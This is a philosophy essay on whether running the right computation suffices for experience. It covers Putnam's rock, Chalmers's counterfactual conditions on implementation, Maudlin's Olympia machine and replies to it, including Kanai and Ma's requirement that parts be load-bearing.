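The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Other groupings of the rock's states would match it to any other automaton without inputs. If passing through the right sequence of states were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Block's bucket of water matched a parity machine by the same trick.

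Chalmers objects that the rock fails to satisfy the right conditionals, not that the groupings are strange, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. An implementation must go from a to b however it came to be in a, but a slightly different environment might have pushed the rock into some other state. The automaton's table may also contain states that do not come up on this run. If C is such a state and the table has a transition from C to D, the rock must have a physical state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D. Putnam's construction provides no physical state for C.

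Ma and Kanai answer Putnam in much the same way. They accept that a single sequence of states fits many computations, but regard a real mechanism as an organised space of possible sequences.

### Clocks, dials and states with parts

Chalmers then shows that simple systems can meet his stricter requirement. Suppose a rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that stays in whichever position someone puts it, such as a mark on the rock's surface.

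Let the automaton have two separate loops, one between A and B and the other between C and D. We can match each combination of clock state and dial position with a state of the automaton:

| Dial position | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 | Clock state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, but it would have gone through C, D, C, D if the dial had been at 2. Every transition in the automaton's table now has a reliable counterpart in the rock, including those that never occur. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, provided the clock does not run out of states.

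Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow fixed sequences that never branch. The clock and dial cannot reproduce the branching of automata with inputs, since the clock moves to the same next state whatever the input.

Putnam had made a weaker claim about automata with inputs, that a system realises one if it has the right input-output relations. He concluded that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviorism". Chalmers replies that Putnam's construction again covers only the inputs that actually arrive, but he finds that another simple addition, an input memory, repairs it. This part enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a complete list of past inputs would. A system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that shares its input-output relations.

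In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 in either case. Adding a dial and an input memory to the first machine makes it implement the second, although it still does no arithmetic. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive. It also means that any two people with the same behavioural dispositions would be mentally alike as long as each carried a dial and a video camera, so functionalism would differ from behaviourism less than functionalists wanted.

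Chalmers also describes a shorter route to behaviourism. Suppose a system implements two automata, each sufficient to produce its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one. We might think that the system's mental properties depend only on the simpler automaton. Since any two automata with the same input-output relations implement a common smaller one, systems that behave alike would, on this principle, have the same mental properties. Chalmers advises functionalists to reject the principle or stop relying on automata of this kind. Canonical functionalism, developed thirty years later, starts from the smallest automaton.

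Chalmers turns to combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts. Each state is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a table gives each component's next value as a function of the whole current list and the input. Kanai and Ma's XOR machine is a small example with two components. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the transitions hold for every combination of values.

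A separate input memory in each region would not satisfy this condition. If someone changed the second component, the first would usually have to respond, but a region that records only its own past and the inputs has no information about the change. Each region would have to record the whole previous state instead. With three components, every record would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers thinks that no physically possible system could do this. He is still troubled that such a system is logically possible, and suggests that a future definition might require a uniform mechanism behind each transition. Curtis Brown objects that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to those that combinatorial automata were supposed to exclude.

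Chalmers's definition now covers what each part of the system would do if any other part were different, as well as what the whole system would do if its inputs were different. He thinks a mind must have this sensitivity. A videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it would not be a cognitive system, because "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way". A person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still has this possibility, since her state would change if someone stimulated her optic nerve.

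### Olympia

The opposite worry is that this extra structure has nothing to do with what anyone is experiencing. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that no theory can make experience depend on running the right program, and he does so by designing the laziest machine that could run one. His argument has three premises:

1. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. Two systems engaged in exactly the same activity have the same experiences, if they have any.
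2. For any kind of experience, there is some program and some set of data such that every machine that runs the program on those data has the experience.
3. A system can have an experience only if it is performing a non-trivial computation.

A computational theory needs the second and third premises. Without the third, a system with no interesting computational structure could be conscious, so computation would not be essential to consciousness. Maudlin defends the first, the activity premise, by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times, and that surgeons can produce a pain or a visual experience by stimulating the brain at the time. He also asks how a motionless object that has no effect on a system could change what the system feels.

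The construction begins with an ordinary Turing machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara has a table of internal states and reads and changes symbols on a tape, one location at a time. The tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

Maudlin next rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache program. If she visits a trough twice, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so they always hold the same symbol. Klara now moves straight along the row when she runs the program.

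A much simpler device can make the same changes to the water. An armature moves from left to right, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. It does what Klara would have done, in the same order, but would do so whatever the troughs contained. By the third premise, the armature has no experiences, because it is not processing information.

Finally, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and chains the float to a copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each copy in the state Klara would have reached at that trough. If a trough contains what it should when the armature arrives, its float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy then takes over, while another chain stops the armature. One last copy is ready to continue after the final trough. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia.

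Given any set of data, Olympia does what Klara would do, so she is running Klara's program even when only the armature is moving. By the second premise, she has a toothache. But if the troughs contain the expected data, none of the copies of Klara moves. Disconnecting the copies would not change the armature's activity, so by the first premise the armature would still have a toothache. By the third premise it would not, so the premises contradict one another.

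Maudlin's argument does not depend on the intuition that hoses and troughs are the wrong materials for a mind. He says he cannot see why pulses of water should be less able to produce a toothache than impulses in neurons.

### Giving up the activity premise

One could reply that Olympia's physical activity does change when someone disconnects the copies, because disconnecting them changes what would happen if the water levels were different. Maudlin answers by comparing this to removing a few pins that the ball never touches from a pinball machine. The ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain its movement in the same way. The missing pins would have mattered only if somebody had launched the ball differently. Maudlin adds that if we could count any convenient difference as a difference in physical activity, even someone who believed in immaterial souls could accept the premise.

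A computationalist could instead reject the premise and hold that experience depends on a system's whole physical structure, including its inactive parts. Integrated information theory, for example, counts inactive elements as part of the structure that determines experience, as Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*.

Maudlin tries to show that the consequences would be strange. Somebody could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each blocked copy of Klara, without touching them. The copies would then jam if released, so Olympia would no longer be running the program, and her toothache could disappear. Or the chains might slowly rust while she runs the same program on the same data every day. On the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache would stop, although the armature's movements had not changed.

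He gives a similar example with a brain. Suppose researchers record every neuron's firing during two episodes and the recordings match exactly. They would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times. But between the episodes, someone may have cut a connection between neurons that took no part in either. If experience depends on what the brain would do, the researchers have to consider that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

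This is a serious problem, but it does not prove the activity premise. By construction, the person says and does the same things in both episodes, so no report could show whether the cut made a difference to their experience. Campero and colleagues repeat Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. This suggests that activity matters, but it does not show whether unused structure matters too, because no anaesthetic changes the unused structure alone.

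Chalmers's argument about fading qualia makes it harder for him to reject the premise. Suppose surgeons remove, one at a time, the connections that a woman's brain will not use during the next five minutes. At the end, her brain can go through only one sequence of states. If she has no experience during those five minutes, her experience must have faded or vanished as the surgeons removed the unused connections, yet she would have gone on describing it in the same words. Chalmers found such a mistake implausible when surgeons replaced neurons with chips. He could reply that her functional organisation has changed in this case, but she is no more able to notice the change than she was with the chips. Bishop also criticises Chalmers for relying on unrealised transitions, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Chalmers wrote in 1996 only that Maudlin's argument needed a detailed treatment of its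 own.

### Replaying a recorded brain

A replay seems at first to be a much simpler version of Olympia. Suppose engineers record every neuron's activity while a woman has a toothache, then make her neurons fire again in the same pattern. If experience depends only on activity, it seems the toothache must return.

Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons and give each neuron an "impulse cartridge", which stimulates it at exactly the times when its neighbours would have done so. They then scatter the neurons across the universe. The neurons still fire in the same pattern, but it is hard to believe that anyone is having the experience.

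A computationalist can easily deny that the scattered brain is conscious, because its neuron B fires whatever neuron A does, whereas in the original brain B would not have fired if A had not. Kanai and Ma deny that a film of a brain is conscious for a similar reason, since changing one frame would not change the next.

But these cases involve different physical processes, so we don't need unrealised possibilities to distinguish them. In the original brain, a signal from A makes B fire, whereas in the scattered brain a cartridge does. Someone who accepts the activity premise can therefore count the causal connections between events as part of the activity and deny that the replay has the experience.

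We can separate the causal connections from the counterfactuals by imagining the cartridges on standby. The neurons stay connected, and A's signal still makes B fire. But a cartridge would fire B if the signal failed to arrive, and a damper would stop B from firing when it is silent in the recording. Every other neuron also has a cartridge and a damper. During the toothache the neurons follow the recorded pattern by themselves, so the cartridges and dampers never act.

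The woman's brain would now produce the recorded pattern whatever happened to it, so its counterfactual organisation has changed greatly and is almost the same as a trace player's. Yet each of her neurons is still firing because of the same signals as before. It would be surprising if her toothache stopped because of installed equipment that did nothing.

This supports the view, which Maudlin prefers to computationalism, that a mental state depends on the causal processes that actually produce behaviour. This view is still a kind of functionalism, because the same causal pattern could occur in other materials, but it is not canonical functionalism.

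### Requiring the input to have an effect

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, keeps a computational theory by denying that Olympia computes anything on the run in question. He argues that the input to a genuine computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia does not meet this condition, because the water in the troughs does not cause the armature to fill or empty them. The second premise then gives no reason to think that Olympia has a toothache, and the contradiction disappears.

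Barnes's condition explains why Olympia looks like a fraud, but it may not exclude a better-designed Olympia. Suppose the armature stops at each trough until a float in the expected position releases a spring that pushes it on. The water now helps to cause every step, but the copies of Klara are still idle. Barnes could require the water to influence what the armature does, and not only whether it moves on. But on a single run, each trough contains only one thing when the armature arrives. We would naturally take the claim that its contents influence which action follows to mean that different contents would have led to a different action, and this is true of Olympia because of the copies of Klara.

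Klein proposes a different account of what it takes to implement a program. On his dispositional theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. No extra structure is necessary, so a system can implement a program running on some possible inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

Suppose an input of 1 to the parity device trips a lever that changes the display, while an input of 0 leaves the lever alone. If every input in a run is 0, the lever never moves, so jamming it makes no difference to what happens. Under the usual definition, the jammed device is no longer computing parity, but under Klein's definition it could still be implementing the parity program for sequences of 0s. An experience that depended on this computation would then not have to vanish when the lever jammed.

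Klein needs to set a minimum number of inputs that a system must be able to handle to count as running a program. If one set of data were enough, the armature might count as running Klara's program on that set, and a replay might count too. His reference to intrinsic properties may exclude the armature, because Maudlin identifies its successive states by which trough it is above, which is a relation to something else. But an engineer could fit the armature with a counter that advances at each trough, and Klein would then have to explain why the counter's changes are not the right kind.

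Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks a computational theory survives Maudlin's argument. She argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

### Idle parts and silent neurons

Kanai and Ma try to meet Maudlin's challenge without giving up counterfactuals. Their June 2026 paper requires the parts that support unrealised transitions to be "load-bearing", meaning that they must also help produce what the system does on the actual run. Their example is the register for y in their XOR machine. The machine reads and overwrites this register at every step, and altering it would change later steps. Olympia's unrealised transitions depend on machinery that does nothing, so they do not count by this standard.

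They mistakenly write that Olympia's armature is "precisely the kind of component that is idle on the actual trajectory", and that removing it would leave the present dynamics untouched. In Maudlin's construction, the armature produces all the activity, so nothing would happen without it. The idle parts are the blocked copies of Klara and the chains that lead to them.

This is easy to correct, and the reply then has some force. If the copies of Klara do not count, Olympia lacks most of the transitions in Klara's table, and therefore lacks the organisation that produces a toothache, with or without the copies. This is close to Maudlin's concluding proposal that the physical activity itself must support whatever counterfactuals a mind requires.

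But Kanai and Ma's formal definition does not seem to exclude the copies. They say that idle parts fail two of its conditions. The first is that interventions must produce systematic changes in the system's states. The copies meet this condition, because emptying a full trough would release one of them and stop the armature. The second is that the structure must not depend on how we label the parts. The copies meet this one too, because the chains connect the floats to the blocks under any labelling. Kanai and Ma describe the parts they want to exclude as disconnected or merely appended, but the copies are connected, even if they may be appended. The requirement that a part be active on the actual run therefore needs its own justification.

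Applied as a general rule, this requirement excludes too much. When someone looks at a red wall, many of the neurons her brain needs to respond to green are silent. If silent neurons do not count, her brain lacks the transitions that green would trigger while she looks at the wall, and so lacks the organisation that the theory attributes to it. Similarly, the parity device's lever is idle during a run of 0s, so the device would not have the structure of a parity device until somebody entered a 1.

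Kanai and Ma could answer that a silent neuron is not idle, because it maintains a voltage across its membrane and its silence can affect other cells. For example, a neuron may fire because the one that usually inhibits it has stopped. Campero and colleagues similarly argue that a unit in an artificial network carries information even when it does not fire, just as a 0 does in a list of numbers. On this view, an inactive part plays a causal role if the system's next state would have been different had that part been active.

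But this would make the copies of Klara count again. If one of them had been running, the chain would have stopped the armature, so their stillness makes a difference in the same sense as the neuron's silence. Kanai and Ma might require each part to be active at least occasionally in normal use. Then Olympia's copies would count if her owner regularly gave her other data, and whether she had a toothache today would depend on what he did with her on other days.

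Olympia does seem to differ from a brain in an important way. In a brain, the same neurons take part in many different responses, whereas Olympia has one device for what happens and a separate collection of machines for the responses that don't happen. A good account of this difference would probably refer to how the parts of a system share their work over time, since whether a part is active on the present run is too simple a test.

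### Whether behaviourism has the same problem

Putnam's argument about the rock does not threaten dispositional behaviourism, because it relies on grouping a system's internal states however we like, and behaviourists do not identify mental states with internal states. They must still say which inputs and outputs count, but Putnam accepted that nobody can assign these arbitrarily.

Olympia, a machine imagined by Tim Maudlin, is a problem for a behaviourist who holds that pain is a disposition. Its chains would engage backup machinery if its input were different, but they can't do this if they are rusted. Olympia's dispositions therefore depend on whether its chains are sound, so it may be in pain in one case and not in the other, even when exactly the same things are happening in both.

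The behaviourist can answer one version of the case with a reply from the debate about masks. The pieces of metal hanging between Klara's gears might only mask Olympia's dispositions, as foam masks the fragility of a glass, so adding them would not take away her pain. A functionalist could say the same. But this reply fails for the rusting chains, because they are part of Olympia and have really become weaker.

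Canonical functionalists hold that systems with the same profile are alike in consciousness. This premise leads to trouble if they also accept that experience depends only on present activity, even though it doesn't imply that systems with different profiles must differ in consciousness, and so doesn't commit them to saying that the rust ends the toothache.

For any conscious system and any five minutes of its life, we could in principle build an Olympia with the same complete profile, whose active part merely replays the system's outputs during those five minutes. Kanai and Ma's premise implies that this Olympia would have the same experiences. If only activity matters, the active part would still have them with everything else disconnected. The disconnected part would then have the profile of a trace player, since it would give the recorded outputs whatever its inputs were. The same premise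 therefore implies that every trace player with that recording would have the experiences too.

This would be the crudest form of behaviourism, which holds that producing the right outputs for five minutes is enough for five minutes of experience. A canonical functionalist can avoid it only by rejecting the activity premise and accepting that idle structure can matter. A dispositional behaviourist about pain has to do the same, because the argument works equally well from her premise that systems with the same dispositions are alike in mind.

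It is easier to argue that responses that never happen matter to other mental states. Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than tickles and itches, and we don't expect a person's knowledge of French to consist in what is happening in her at this moment. But he sees a difficulty even for intelligence, since an Olympia that solved a problem intelligently would solve it stupidly once someone moved the extra pieces of metal into place. Ryle might have accepted this, given what he said about the drunkard's lucky chess move.
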